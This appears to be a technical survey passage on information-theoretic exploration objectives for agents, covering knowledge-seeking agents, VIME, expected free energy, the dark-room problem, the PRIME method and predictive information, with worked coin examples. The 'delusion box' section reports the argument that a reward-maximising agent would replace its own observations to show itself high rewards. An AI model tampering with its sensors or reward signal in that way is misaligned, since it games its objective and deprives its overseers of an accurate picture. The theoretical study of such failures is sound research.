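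Entropy can mislead an agent even if no observation is random. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example that arises because Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stop producing output. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action α produces a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1. Action β produces a 0 in both with probability 0.5. If an action produces no observation, the environment ends. When the agent sums only over actual observations, α has an entropy of 0.432 bits and β has 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Rescaling the predicted probabilities to sum to one fixes this, because α then has an entropy of 1 bit and β has 0.

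### What knowledge seekers eventually learn

A Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior eventually learns the value of its own behaviour, but it may never learn what its other actions would have led to. Knowledge-seeking agents have stronger guarantees. Leike and Hutter report that both the Shannon and the KL agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of their policy converges to the best possible value with probability one. Orseau and colleagues define the KL agent for stochastic environments, with any countable class of hypotheses and any prior over it, and show that its predictions become correct even for actions it doesn't take.

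One would expect this from the limit on total information, at least if Θ has finite entropy. If the agent kept finding plans whose expected information gain exceeded some fixed positive amount, it would keep following them, and its expected total would grow without limit, which is impossible. The expected gain from the best available plan must therefore approach zero. If the agent's remaining hypotheses still made noticeably different predictions about an untried action, trying that action would be informative, so such differences cannot last.

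This sketch doesn't cover Solomonoff's prior, which has infinite entropy. Leike and Hutter define the Shannon and KL values over a finite lifetime, which keeps them finite for any finite set of observations. According to Orseau and colleagues, the KL agent also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An agent in a trap has little left to observe, so the KL agent assigns a low value to a trap it foresees.

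An agent that also seeks reward can use information gain to decide when to explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, compares the highest available information value with a threshold that shrinks over time. Above the threshold, the agent follows the best information-seeking policy for a set number of steps. Otherwise it follows the best reward-seeking policy for one step. If the agent discounts future rewards steeply enough, its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero in every computable stochastic environment. AIXI has no such guarantee because it explores too little to overcome a misleading prior.

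None of these agents can run on a real computer. Leike and Hutter prove that policies arbitrarily close to the optimal knowledge-seeking policy are "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it reaches the correct one, but can never detect when it has done so.

### The delusion box

An agent might tamper with its own sensors instead of learning about the world. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with any function of them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to show itself high rewards. They also argued that agents that pursue goals or try to predict well would use it, but that their knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using it.

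The definition of information gain makes this result plausible. If the agent knows the function d that the box applies, then

I(d(O);Θ | a) ≤ I(O;Θ | a)

Processing an observation can destroy information about the world but can't create any. If the agent puts a filter on its camera that always shows heads, the drawn coin gives it 0 bits of information instead of 0.311. A reversible filter, such as one that swaps heads and tails, preserves all the information. If the agent doesn't know what a filter does, it has a reason to try it, but only until it finds out.

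This protection depends on the agent's model including the box. The Shannon agent also lacks it in a world with chance, because static has more entropy than most real scenes. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that one could well regard staring at a detuned television as "self-delusion".

### VIME and its successors

Computing information gain exactly requires a posterior over all the model's parameters, which is intractable for a neural network with thousands of weights. Counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state doesn't scale either. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot with 26 state and action dimensions, where dividing each dimension into ten intervals would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

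VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, uses a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, independent of the others, and φ stands for all these numbers. After every transition, the agent estimates how far that transition would shift the distribution of the weights, and adds this to its external reward r:

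r′ = r + η · KL[r(θ | φ_new) ‖ r(θ | φ_old)]

The constant η sets the strength of the urge to explore. To save time, the agent considers just one optimisation step from the old distribution, and approximates the divergence that results. The contribution from the means of the weights is

½ λ² Σᵢ σᵢ² gᵢ²

where λ is the step size, σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i, and gᵢ measures how strongly the new transition pushes on that weight's mean. A transition therefore earns a large reward if it pushes on weights about which the network is still uncertain. The network itself trains periodically on a store of recent transitions, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses r′ to improve the policy.

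Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks, some with very sparse rewards. In one, a car receives a reward only when it gets out of a valley, and in another, a cheetah receives one only after moving forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal in these tasks. VIME performed significantly better than such simple exploration methods across a variety of tasks.

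VIME rewards the agent for the change in belief that actually occurred, whereas the exact objective uses the expected change, so the agent can't judge an action before trying it. VIME also departs from the exact objective by dividing each divergence by a typical value from recent trajectories. This keeps the reward at a useful size as learning slows down, but the rewards are no longer in bits, and the agent's initial uncertainty no longer limits their sum.

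Houthooft and colleagues also considered the reverse divergence, of the old belief from the new, which they derived from the idea that curiosity rewards better compression of past experience. They noticed no significant difference between the two divergences in their experiments, and explained that the two are nearly equal for small updates. For large updates they can differ greatly, as they did when the drawn coin landed tails.

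Later methods mostly replaced the distribution over weights with an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the same thing. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes the variance of the ensemble's predictions as an approximation of information gain. If we treat each network as one hypothesis, and each predicts a normal distribution with the same noise variance σ², then

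I(O;Θ | a) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + D/σ²)

where D is the variance of the networks' mean predictions. The agent can compute D before it acts, which lets it plan towards states where the networks disagree. Disagreement also fades in front of a noisy television once all the networks have learned the same average picture, while their prediction error stays high. But D alone ignores σ², so it exaggerates the value of observations that are too noisy to settle the disagreement.

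*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) classifies VIME and the later methods MAX and Plan2Explore as information gain about parameters. Plan2Explore trains an ensemble on top of a learned world model and plans inside that model. Belikov (2026) still discusses world models as a way to compute intrinsic rewards, but warns that existing intrinsic objectives can fail to sustain exploration. This is unavoidable for information gain about a discrete Θ, because an agent that has learned everything its model can express has no reason left to prefer one action to another.

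### Dependence on the prior and the model class

The main objection to information gain is that its value depends on what the agent already believes and on which hypotheses it can consider. If the agent gives the two-headed coin a prior probability of 0.01, the first toss is worth only 0.01 bits, even if the coin is two-headed. If the prior is zero, the toss is worth nothing, and no number of heads will change the agent's belief.

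The convergence result answers part of this objection. As long as the true environment has a positive prior probability, the KL agent's predictions eventually become correct, so a poor prior delays learning without changing the end result. But the delay may be longer than a real agent's lifetime. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable environment, but it has the same problem because the length of a description depends on the programming language. A badly chosen language can give any particular environment a tiny weight.

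A harder problem is that two models can give the same probability to every sequence of observations but different information gains. Suppose a machine displays 1,000 random-looking coin flips. In one model, a fair coin produces them as the agent watches. In the other, the machine plays a recording made in advance, and the agent considers all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible recordings equally likely. Both models give heads a probability of ½ on every flip, whatever came before. The agent has nothing to learn in the first model, but in the second, where Θ is the recording, it gains 1 bit from every flip, 1,000 bits in total. The KL agent is therefore immune to noise only if its model does not include the noise in Θ. A similar problem arises if a model assigns noise to hidden states and the agent seeks information about those states.

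A preference for short descriptions only partly helps. A typical recording has no description much shorter than itself, so its weight is tiny. But there are so many recordings that their combined weight isn't negligible, so the agent may watch for some time before the fair coin becomes the more probable explanation.

Information gain also weights every bit about Θ equally. A robot's model may have thousands of parameters for the texture of a carpet and only one for whether the floor will hold the robot's weight. A robot that maximizes information gain will study the carpet if that yields more bits per step. Biehl and colleagues note that the mutual information can refer to any subset of the parameters, so a designer can leave out those for the carpet, but must then decide in advance which parameters are worth learning about.

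## Expected free energy and its decompositions

Expected free energy, written G, combines information gain with preferences about what the agent will observe. Lower values are better, so the action-value function is −G.

### The definition and its two splits

The preferences take the form of a probability distribution c(o), which gives a high probability to observations the agent prefers. For a single future step, leaving out the parameters Θ and the record h for now,

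G(a) = E[log₂ q(x | a) − log₂ c(o, x)]

E averages over q(o, x | a), the observations and states that the agent predicts if it takes action a. The term c(o, x) is a copy of the agent's model, biased towards what it prefers. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, build this copy by keeping the agent's inferences about states and replacing its prediction of observations with its preferences, which gives c(o, x) = c(o) · q(x | o, a). Substituting this into the definition gives the first split:

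G(a) = −E[log₂ c(o)] − I(O;X | a)

The first term is the average surprise of the observations under the preferences. Its negative is called extrinsic value. The second term is the expected information gain about the hidden state, also called epistemic value or salience. An action has a low G if it is expected to lead to preferred observations or to observations that reveal the state.

To get the second split, we write the average surprise as KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] + H(O | a), and the information gain as H(O | a) − H(O | X, a). The entropy H(O | a) cancels, leaving

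G(a) = KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] + H(O | X, a)

The first term is risk, the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. Summing G over several steps can cause the double counting described earlier. Researchers dispute whether G follows from variational free energy, which has a similar formula.

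Suppose a coin lies on a table, equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent can look at it through a clean camera or through a smudged one that is right 80% of the time. It can also look at a photograph of a coin showing heads, which has nothing to do with the coin on the table. The agent's preferences give heads a probability of 0.8. The terms, in bits, are as follows.

| Action | Average surprise | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
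|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera | 1.322 | 1 | 0.322 | 0 | 0.322 |
| Smudged camera | 1.322 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.722 | 1.044 |
| Photograph | 0.322 | 0 | 0.322 | 0 | 0.322 |

Both splits give the same G in every row. The clean camera and the photograph tie because the clean camera's 1 bit of information exactly offsets its showing tails half the time. If the preference for heads is raised to 0.9, the photograph has the lower G, at 0.152 compared with 0.737 for the clean camera. If it is lowered to 0.7, the clean camera has the lower G, at 0.126 compared with 0.515.

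The photograph has zero ambiguity and zero information gain. Low ambiguity means that the agent could predict the observation if it knew the state, but it may still be unable to infer the state from the observation. *Sophisticated Inference* gives switching on a light in the dark as an example of reducing ambiguity. Under the formula, the light reduces ambiguity only if darkness makes the observations noisy. In complete darkness the agent always sees the same thing, so the ambiguity is already zero and any advantage of the light must come from the risk term.

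### Adding unknown parameters

If the agent is also uncertain about the parameters, we replace the state x in the definition with the pair (x, θ). The information gain is then about both, and the chain rule divides it into two parts:

G(a) = −E[log₂ c(o)] − I(O;X | a) − I(O;Θ | X, a)

The last term, novelty, equals the information gain I(O;Θ | a) from the previous section if the agent already knows the state, but the two can differ if it doesn't. Suppose there is a probability of ½ that the clean camera is wired to swap heads and tails. A reading of "heads" then gives the agent no information about the coin alone or the wiring alone. But it rules out two of the four combinations of face and wiring, so the agent gains 1 bit about the pair. This bit counts as novelty in the formula because the reading would reveal the wiring to an agent that knew which face was up.

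In the second split, novelty reduces ambiguity:

G(a) = KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] + H(O | X, a) − I(O;Θ | X, a)

The last two terms together equal H(O | X, Θ, a), the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew both the state and the parameters. *Sophisticated Inference* defines ambiguity as this combined quantity, which already includes novelty, so subtracting novelty again would count it twice.

### Approximate beliefs and preferences over states

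Both splits are rearrangements of one formula. They hold even if the agent's prediction of the state is wrong, provided that it gets its later belief about the state from that prediction by Bayes' rule. If the agent approximates the later belief separately, with some r(x | o), a third term appears, as Millidge and colleagues show:

G(a) = −E[log₂ c(o)] − E KL[r(X | o) ‖ q(X | a)] + E KL[r(X | o) ‖ q(X | o, a)]

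The new term measures the approximation error. An agent that ignores it can overestimate how informative an observation is. If the agent treats the smudged camera's readings as 95% reliable when it updates its belief, it credits the camera with 0.714 bits of information instead of 0.278.

Some papers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. The biased model is then c(o, x) = c(x) · q(o | x), and

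G(a) = KL[q(X | a) ‖ c(X)] + H(O | X, a)

Millidge and colleagues call this mathematically equivalent to the version with preferred observations. But their derivation assumes that the agent's actual inference q(x | o, a) matches c(x | o), the inference it would make if it started out expecting its preferred states. *Sophisticated Inference* gives the general relation:

KL[q(X | a) ‖ c(X)] = KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] + E KL[q(X | o, a) ‖ c(X | o)]

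Here c(O) is the distribution of observations that the preferred states would produce. If the agent prefers the coin to be heads with probability 0.8, the smudged camera has a risk of 0.322 bits over states but 0.100 bits over observations. The other 0.222 bits come from the difference between what the agent expects and what it prefers, not from poor inference, because the agent in this example is exactly Bayesian.

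The choice also affects behaviour. With preferences over states, the clean camera and the photograph have the same expected free energy however strong the preference, because looking doesn't change the coin and both have zero ambiguity. An agent that plans only one step ahead then has no reason to find out which face is up.

### Two ways to remove the preferences

Something outside the agent's beliefs, such as a designer or evolution, has to supply c. An objective without external goals would keep only the "intrinsic part" of G, but the two splits suggest different ways to do this.

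Biehl and colleagues delete the risk term. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, negative ambiguity plus novelty remains:

M_deleted = −H(O | X, a) + I(O;Θ | X, a) = −H(O | X, Θ, a)

The alternative is to keep the formula and make the preferences flat, so that c gives each of K possible observations the probability 1/K. The average surprise is then log₂ K for every action. Since a constant doesn't affect the choice, we can drop it and get

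M_flat = I(O;X | a) + I(O;Θ | X, a)

The comparison that follows is an original derivation from these two formulas, not a result from the literature. Flat preferences don't remove risk. They turn it into log₂ K − H(O | a), which is lower for more varied observations. The two objectives therefore differ by the entropy of the observations:

M_flat − M_deleted = H(O | a)

The difference is clearest when the agent already knows X, for example when it is uncertain only about the type of coin it is about to toss. Ambiguity is then the whole entropy of the toss, and novelty is the learnable part of that entropy. In M_deleted, novelty cancels the learnable part of the ambiguity, leaving only a penalty for noise. In M_flat, novelty remains as a reward. The values in bits for the four coins of the previous section are as follows.

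| What the agent believes about the coin | Ambiguity | Novelty | Risk deleted | Preferences flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-headed or fair, equally likely | 0.811 | 0.311 | −0.5 | 0.311 |
| Certainly fair | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An agent that drops the risk term from expected free energy is indifferent between a coin it knows to be two-headed and a coin whose type a single toss would reveal. It also prefers the known two-headed coin to one that might be fair, even though it could learn something from the second. An agent with flat preferences ranks the coins by information gain, as the KL version of the knowledge-seeking agent does.

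The weakness of M_flat is noise in the hidden state, the problem mentioned in the previous section. If X is the face a fair coin will show, and the agent sees it through a noiseless camera, I(O;X | a) is 1 bit for every toss, however many times the agent has tossed the coin.

### The special cases

*Sophisticated Inference* presents several well-known objectives as special cases of G. The table gives the assumption required for each, where N is the number of states.

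| Objective | Assumption | What G becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian experimental design | All observations are equally preferred | log₂ K − I(O;X,Θ) |
| KL control | Observations reveal the state exactly | KL divergence of predicted from preferred states |
| Maximum entropy | Observations reveal the state exactly, and all states are equally preferred | log₂ N − H(X) |
| Expected utility | Information gain is zero, or the same for every action | −E[log₂ c(o)], plus a constant |

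The first case is Lindley's measure from statistics. KL control is an engineering method that steers a system towards a target distribution of states. *Sophisticated Inference* also derives KL control by giving ambiguity a weight β. Setting β = 1 gives G, and setting β = 0 leaves only the risk over states. The maximum entropy case is an instance of Lindley's measure, because information gain about a perfectly observed state equals the entropy of that state.

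If a task gives each observation a utility, setting c(o) proportional to 2 raised to that utility makes −E[log₂ c(o)] equal to minus the expected utility, plus a constant. When the state is observed perfectly, expected free energy reduces only to KL control, which can rank actions differently from expected utility. *Sophisticated Inference* claims instead that active inference reduces to optimal control and reinforcement learning if we ignore uncertainty about hidden states.

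Suppose the preferences give outcome A a probability of ½ and outcomes B and C ¼ each, and the agent sees each outcome perfectly. One action always leads to A, and the other leads to B or C with equal probability. Their expected log preferences are −1 and −2 bits, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the first action. Both actions have a G of 1 bit, so an agent that minimises G is indifferent. Spreading probability over several outcomes, as the preferences do, offsets the second action's lower expected log preference. This offset disappears if the agent can predict the outcome of every action with certainty.

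Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, takes such special cases as a sign that theories from economics, machine learning and psychology may fit into a single framework. The algebra supports a common formula, but each case depends on an extra assumption about the agent's preferences or the environment, and the formula does not determine which assumption fits a given agent.

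### Sophisticated inference

So far, G has scored one step or a fixed sequence of actions. The recursive version in *Sophisticated Inference* is closed-loop. Let b be the agent's current belief, b′ its belief after the next observation, and g(b, a) the risk plus ambiguity of the next step. Then, with everything in nats,

G(b, a) = g(b, a) + E_o Σ π(a′ | b′) · G(b′, a′)

π(a′ | b′) ∝ exp(−G(b′, a′))

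The sum runs over the possible next actions a′. For each belief b′ it might come to hold, the agent averages G over these actions, giving more weight to those with a low G, and then averages over the observations. The agent therefore predicts that it will later usually, but not always, choose the best action.

Evaluating the whole tree of actions and outcomes would be impractical, so the agent stops following a branch once the probability of its action or outcome falls below 1/16. A maze with 64 locations and five actions has about 10¹⁰ four-step paths. The agent usually evaluated several hundred of them, which took a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

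The first test compared three agents in a T-maze, where a simulated rat starts at the centre. One of the two upper arms holds a reward and the other a punishment. The lower arm holds a cue that shows, with 95% reliability, which upper arm holds the reward. The rat makes two moves in each of 32 trials, and after the first few trials the reward is always on the left.

- A rat that planned two moves ahead confidently visited the cue first, and from trial 16 went straight to the left arm.
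- A rat that minimised G one move ahead also visited the cue, with less confidence, and made the switch earlier, at trial 10.
- A rat that considered only expected preference had no reason to choose the cue over staying at the centre. In some trials it stayed there and learned nothing.

Looking further ahead therefore gave no clear advantage in this version. It did when visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. The cue provides at most 1 bit about which arm holds the reward, so the information from a visit no longer outweighs the penalty in a single step. The rat that looked one move ahead stayed at the centre in every trial, while the rat that looked two moves ahead still visited the cue because it took into account the reward it could collect afterwards.

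The second test was an 8 × 8 maze in which some locations gave mild shocks. Rats that knew where the shocks were and preferred to be near the centre got stuck behind a barrier of shocks if they planned one or three steps ahead. When they planned four steps ahead, they found the shortest path, although it sometimes led away from the centre.

To isolate curiosity, the researchers then removed the rat's knowledge of the shocks and its preference for the centre, leaving uncertainty about the parameters. With the novelty term, the rat visited nearly every location in 64 moves. Without it, the rat made one move, returned to the entrance and stayed there. When the researchers restored the preference for the centre, the rat explored only the part of the maze it needed and learned the shortest path within four attempts of eight moves each. These are single deterministic runs on problems that *Sophisticated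 Inference* calls "rather trivial", so they show what each term does but don't measure how well the method performs in general.

### The dark room

The rat that stayed at the entrance behaved like the agent in an old objection to theories in which agents minimise surprise. A dark, silent room is perfectly predictable, so such an agent should find one and never leave. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes the answer Friston, Thornton and Clark gave in 2012, which relies on "phenotypic priors", the expectations that come with being a particular kind of creature. An animal that expects food and warmth would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising.

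In a 2013 commentary, Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer called the appeal to evolved priors unsatisfying. They proposed that agents should maximise mutual information instead of minimising entropy. Mutual information is high only if observations are varied and the agent's model can account for the variety, so it is low in a dark room, where observations don't vary.

We can compare these answers using the formulas above. In a completely dark room whose behaviour the agent knows, H(O | a), H(O | X, a) and both kinds of information gain are zero.

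- An agent that minimises the entropy of its observations can't do better than the dark room.
- An agent that maximises M_deleted can't do better either, because M_deleted is never positive and the dark room gives it a value of zero.
- An agent that maximises M_flat can't do worse, because M_flat is never negative and the room again gives it zero. This agrees with Little and Sommer's proposal.
- For an agent that minimises the full G, the room has a value of −log₂ c(dark), so the decision depends on its preferences.

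The last case is the answer that relies on priors, and it has the same limit as the photograph example. Information gain can draw an agent out of the dark room only if the agent doesn't prefer darkness too strongly. An agent that minimizes G will avoid the room if its preferences exclude it, but otherwise it may stay. Little and Sommer's answer needs no such preferences, but it has the same weakness as M_flat. If the noise is in the hidden state, the agent may leave the dark room and then sit in front of a detuned television.

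### A preference-free version from 2026

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed an objective that is meant to avoid both the dark room and the television. It applies to agents that see the state of the environment directly. Information gain about the state then equals the entropy of the next state, noise included, so they drop that term. They keep the information gain about the parameters and add a penalty for noise. With X′ for the next state, the objective is

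U(a) = I(X′;Θ | a) − λ · H(X′ | Θ, a)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term isn't part of standard expected free energy, because ambiguity is zero if the agent sees the state. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe it as their own addition. An equivalent form is

U(a) = H(X′ | a) − (1 + λ) · H(X′ | Θ, a)

An agent that maximises U seeks surprises that it can learn to explain and avoids those it can't. If the next state is the result of the toss and λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, then U for the four coins in the earlier table is 0, 1, 0.061 and −0.5 bits. When λ = 0, there is no penalty and U is the information gain. When λ exceeds about 0.62, U is negative for the coin that might be fair, so the agent prefers a known two-headed coin, from which it can learn nothing.

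Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that the dark-room problem doesn't arise, since the agent has no incentive to keep its states constant and only prefers less random changes. They are right about the incentive, because a changing but fully predictable scene has the same value as a dark room. But once the agent has learned everything it can, only the penalty remains, and no action can have a higher value than sitting in the dark. A large enough λ can have the same effect before that point.

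The working system, called PRIME, replaces both terms of U with quantities that are easier to compute, so its reward is no longer in bits:

reward = V_new − λ · ln(1 + max(0, V_noise − α · V_ahead) / σ²)

V_new rewards actions that the agent has rarely tried in similar situations, and falls roughly as 1/N when the number of earlier attempts, N, is large. V_noise estimates how variable the next state is, and σ² sets how much variability counts as significant. V_ahead measures how much novelty the agent expects within the next four steps. If V_ahead is high enough, the penalty disappears, so the agent will cross a noisy area to reach an informative one. The system keeps the reward definition fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, which gives the learning algorithm a stable target.

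Furutanpey and Dustdar compared PRIME with three other intrinsic rewards and a random walker on two 10 × 10 grids, in episodes of 100 steps. In Butterflies, the agent can catch six butterflies that move at random. In Maze, where nothing is random, it has to find a single exit. The agent received no reward for either task, and each method ran 15 times. SMIRL rewards familiar states, Disagreement rewards differences between the predictions of several networks, and RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. The last two columns give the best average over 20 consecutive episodes.

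| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best Butterflies average | Best rate of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | – | 0.00 |
| SMIRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |

PRIME did reasonably well on both tasks with the same settings, whereas SMIRL almost never found the exit and Disagreement caught fewer butterflies than a random walker. RND also handled both tasks, catching slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but performing more reliably in the maze. PRIME largely stopped visiting the exit once it had little left to learn, reaching it in only 4% of episodes by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, and found a similar late decline in the other intrinsic methods.

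The experiments give little evidence about the penalty, which is the new part of the formula. The look-ahead term cancelled it in 70% of training batches in Butterflies and 94% in Maze. Catches fell to 3.34 per episode when the look-ahead term was removed and to 3.29 when the set of networks was reduced to one, but neither test removed the penalty. The butterflies disappear when caught, so neither grid contained a lasting source of noise, and Furutanpey and Dustdar leave the test of noise avoidance to later work.

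The designers also helped PRIME deal with noise. They decided in advance that there was nothing to learn from new arrangements of butterflies, so PRIME counts how often it has tried each action from a given position with a given number of butterflies left, regardless of where the butterflies are. It therefore gets no novelty reward when only their arrangement is new.

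## Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between earlier and later observations. If O₁ is a block of one or more observations and O₂ is the block that follows it, then

I(O₁;O₂) = H(O₂) − H(O₂ | O₁)

The first term measures how varied the later observations are. The second measures how unpredictable they remain once the earlier ones are known. Both terms are zero in a dark room, and they are equal in front of television static, so neither situation has any predictive information.

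The table gives the values in bits for the four coins from the earlier sections. The agent tosses each coin twice, where O₁ is the first toss and O₂ is the second.

| What the agent believes about the coin | Variety | Unpredictability | Predictive information | Information gain from both tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
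| Two-headed or fair, equally likely | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive information and information gain rank these coins in the same order, but their values differ a lot for the coin that might be fair. The agent learns a lot about that coin's type from two tosses, but the first toss does little to help it predict the second.

### Both blocks in the future

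The usual description of predictive information refers to the past and the future. An agent choosing an action already knows its past, however, and a fixed record h has no uncertainty left to share with anything. Biehl and colleagues therefore place both blocks in the future. If k is half the number of remaining steps, rounded down, their action-value function is

M_PI(a) = I(Oₜ,…,Oₜ₊ₖ₋₁ ; Oₜ₊ₖ,…,Oₜ₊₂ₖ₋₁ | a, h)

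The agent predicts the next k observations and the k after those, and values an action sequence by how much the first group would reveal about the second. It has to look at least two steps ahead. If it looks an odd number of steps ahead, the formula leaves out the last observation.

In the earlier coin example, the agent can toss either the drawn coin or a coin it knows to be fair. Tossing the drawn coin twice has a predictive information of 0.074 bits, and the other three sequences have none. An agent that maximises predictive information therefore tosses the drawn coin twice, as does one that maximises information gain. But it is indifferent between tossing the drawn coin once and never tossing it, although it would learn something about the type of coin from one toss. What it learns has value under M_PI only if it helps to predict something else within the same plan.

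### The bound by parameter information

Two tosses of the drawn coin share information only because both depend on the same unknown parameter. To see how this limits predictive information, we apply the chain rule to I(O₁;O₂,Θ) in both possible orders, leaving out a and h:

I(O₁;O₂) + I(O₁;Θ | O₂) = I(O₁;Θ) + I(O₁;O₂ | Θ)

If the two blocks are independent once Θ is known, the last term is zero and

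I(O₁;O₂) = I(O₁;Θ) − I(O₁;Θ | O₂) ≤ I(O₁;Θ)

Swapping the blocks gives the same bound with I(O₂;Θ), so predictive information is at most the information that either block carries about the parameters. The subtracted term is the information about Θ that O₁ provides and O₂ does not, so only the information the blocks share remains.

An agent that adds up the separate information gains of two tosses of the drawn coin counts this overlap twice. Its total is too high by 0.074 bits, which is the predictive information between the tosses. An agent that maximises predictive information seeks such overlap, which an agent that maximises information gain avoids where it can.

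### Growth with the number of observations

The bound becomes an equality if the later block is long enough to reveal everything about Θ that the earlier block does. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied this case. They showed that for a model with K continuous parameters, the information that N observations carry about an unlimited future grows as

I_pred(N) ≈ (K/2) · log₂ N

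plus terms that stay finite. The only thing that N past observations can contribute to predictions about the distant future is knowledge of the parameters. The error in an estimated parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many observations halve the range of plausible values, which is worth 1 bit. Each parameter therefore contributes ½ log₂ N bits. The earlier coin with an unknown probability of heads follows this law with K = 1.

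Bialek and colleagues derive the law from entropies alone. Let H(N) be the entropy of N successive observations from a process whose statistics don't change over time. The predictive information between N observations and the next M is

H(N) + H(M) − H(N + M)

The part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the number of observations cancels out of the predictive information. It comes from the new randomness in each observation and makes up nearly all the entropy of a long series. For the coin with the unknown probability of heads, 1,000 tosses have an entropy of about 726 bits, but only the 4.4 bits (0.6%) about the coin's bias help to predict later tosses.

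Bialek and colleagues illustrate the possible growth rates with simulated chains of a billion spins, tiny magnets that point up or down and influence one another. In the first chain, neighbours influenced each other with a fixed strength, and predictive information stayed constant because only the last spin mattered for predicting the next. In the second, the strength was reset at random every 400,000 spins. An observer could learn the current strength from longer stretches of the chain, so predictive information grew logarithmically. The third chain also had influences over long distances, so an observer could learn more parameters from longer stretches, and predictive information grew as a power of N.

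The leading term of the law doesn't depend on the prior. K is the number of parameters that separately affect the observations, so two parameters that affect them only through their sum count as one. If Θ is discrete, the growth stops at H(Θ), as it does for information gain.

An agent that uses M_PI has a finite future, which lowers the predictive information only slightly. For two equally long blocks, it is about K/2 bits lower than with an unlimited future. For the coin with an unknown bias, 100 tosses carry about 2.2 bits about the next 100, compared with 2.7 bits about all later tosses. The agent's existing knowledge lowers predictive information much more. After 1,000 tosses, the next 100 carry on average only about 0.006 bits about the 100 after them, because the agent already knows the bias well. Where predictive information comes only from unknown parameters, an agent that maximises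 it has less to gain as it learns, just like one that maximises information gain.

### Memory in the hidden states

The bound fails if the hidden states carry memory from one block to the next. Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green, and the agent knows this rule but not which colour comes first. There are no unknown parameters, so the information gain about Θ is zero. But the first observation determines the second, so the predictive information is 1 bit. This bit is the term I(O₁;O₂ | Θ) in the chain-rule equation. For a lamp with a known cycle of eight different colours, the predictive information is 3 bits. Bialek and colleagues point out that a purely periodic signal has finite predictive information, since an observer who knows the phase can predict everything that follows.

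In M_PI the bit disappears as soon as the agent has seen the lamp once, because the record h then contains the phase and determines all future observations. Predictive information stays positive only if the process has both memory and fresh randomness. If the lamp keeps its colour with a probability of 0.9 at each step and otherwise switches, the next observation carries 0.211 bits about the one after it, however long the agent has been watching. Predictive information can therefore motivate an agent that has nothing left to learn. It can also keep the agent in front of a randomly switching lamp whose behaviour it fully understands, so the measure ignores static but not noise that is correlated over time.

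The unknown phase of the alternating lamp never changes, so we could also call it a parameter. The bound would then hold again, with 1 bit on each side. Bialek and colleagues note that the growth of predictive information cannot be used to distinguish unknown parameters from correlations built into the process. A description with parameters and one with long-range correlations are equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to the observations.

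Predictive information has an advantage over information gain, which differed between the fair-coin and recording models of the same 1,000 flips. The predictive information between the two halves of that sequence is zero in both models, because the first 500 flips give no information about the other 500.

### Robots and the time-local version

The 2008 paper that proposed predictive information as an objective for robots studied a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with obstacles. The mutual information between past and future sensor values was highest when the robot both explored the arena and responded to its surroundings. Estimating this quantity from sensor data takes prohibitively long. To avoid this, the paper derives an explicit learning rule for a linear model of the robot, in which the value of the mutual information affects only the speed of learning.

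*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) extended the approach to nonlinear systems. The controller is a simple neural network that adjusts its connection strengths and thresholds while the robot moves. Its objective is the one-step predictive information, I(Sₜ;Sₜ₋₁), where S stands for the sensor values. This equals the full predictive information only if each sensor value depends on the past only through the previous one. Real sensors rarely meet this condition, so Martius and colleagues define their objective by the one-step formula.

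A robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no stable long-run distribution of sensor values from which to calculate this quantity. Their solution is time-local predictive information, which starts from the actual sensor values s at a time τ steps ago and considers how the process could have continued from there:

I^τ = I(Sₜ;Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ₋τ = s)

For the randomly switching lamp, a one-step window gives zero bits because it fixes Sₜ₋₁. A two-step window gives 0.211 bits, the value above, and a very long window gives 0.531 bits because the starting colour no longer matters.

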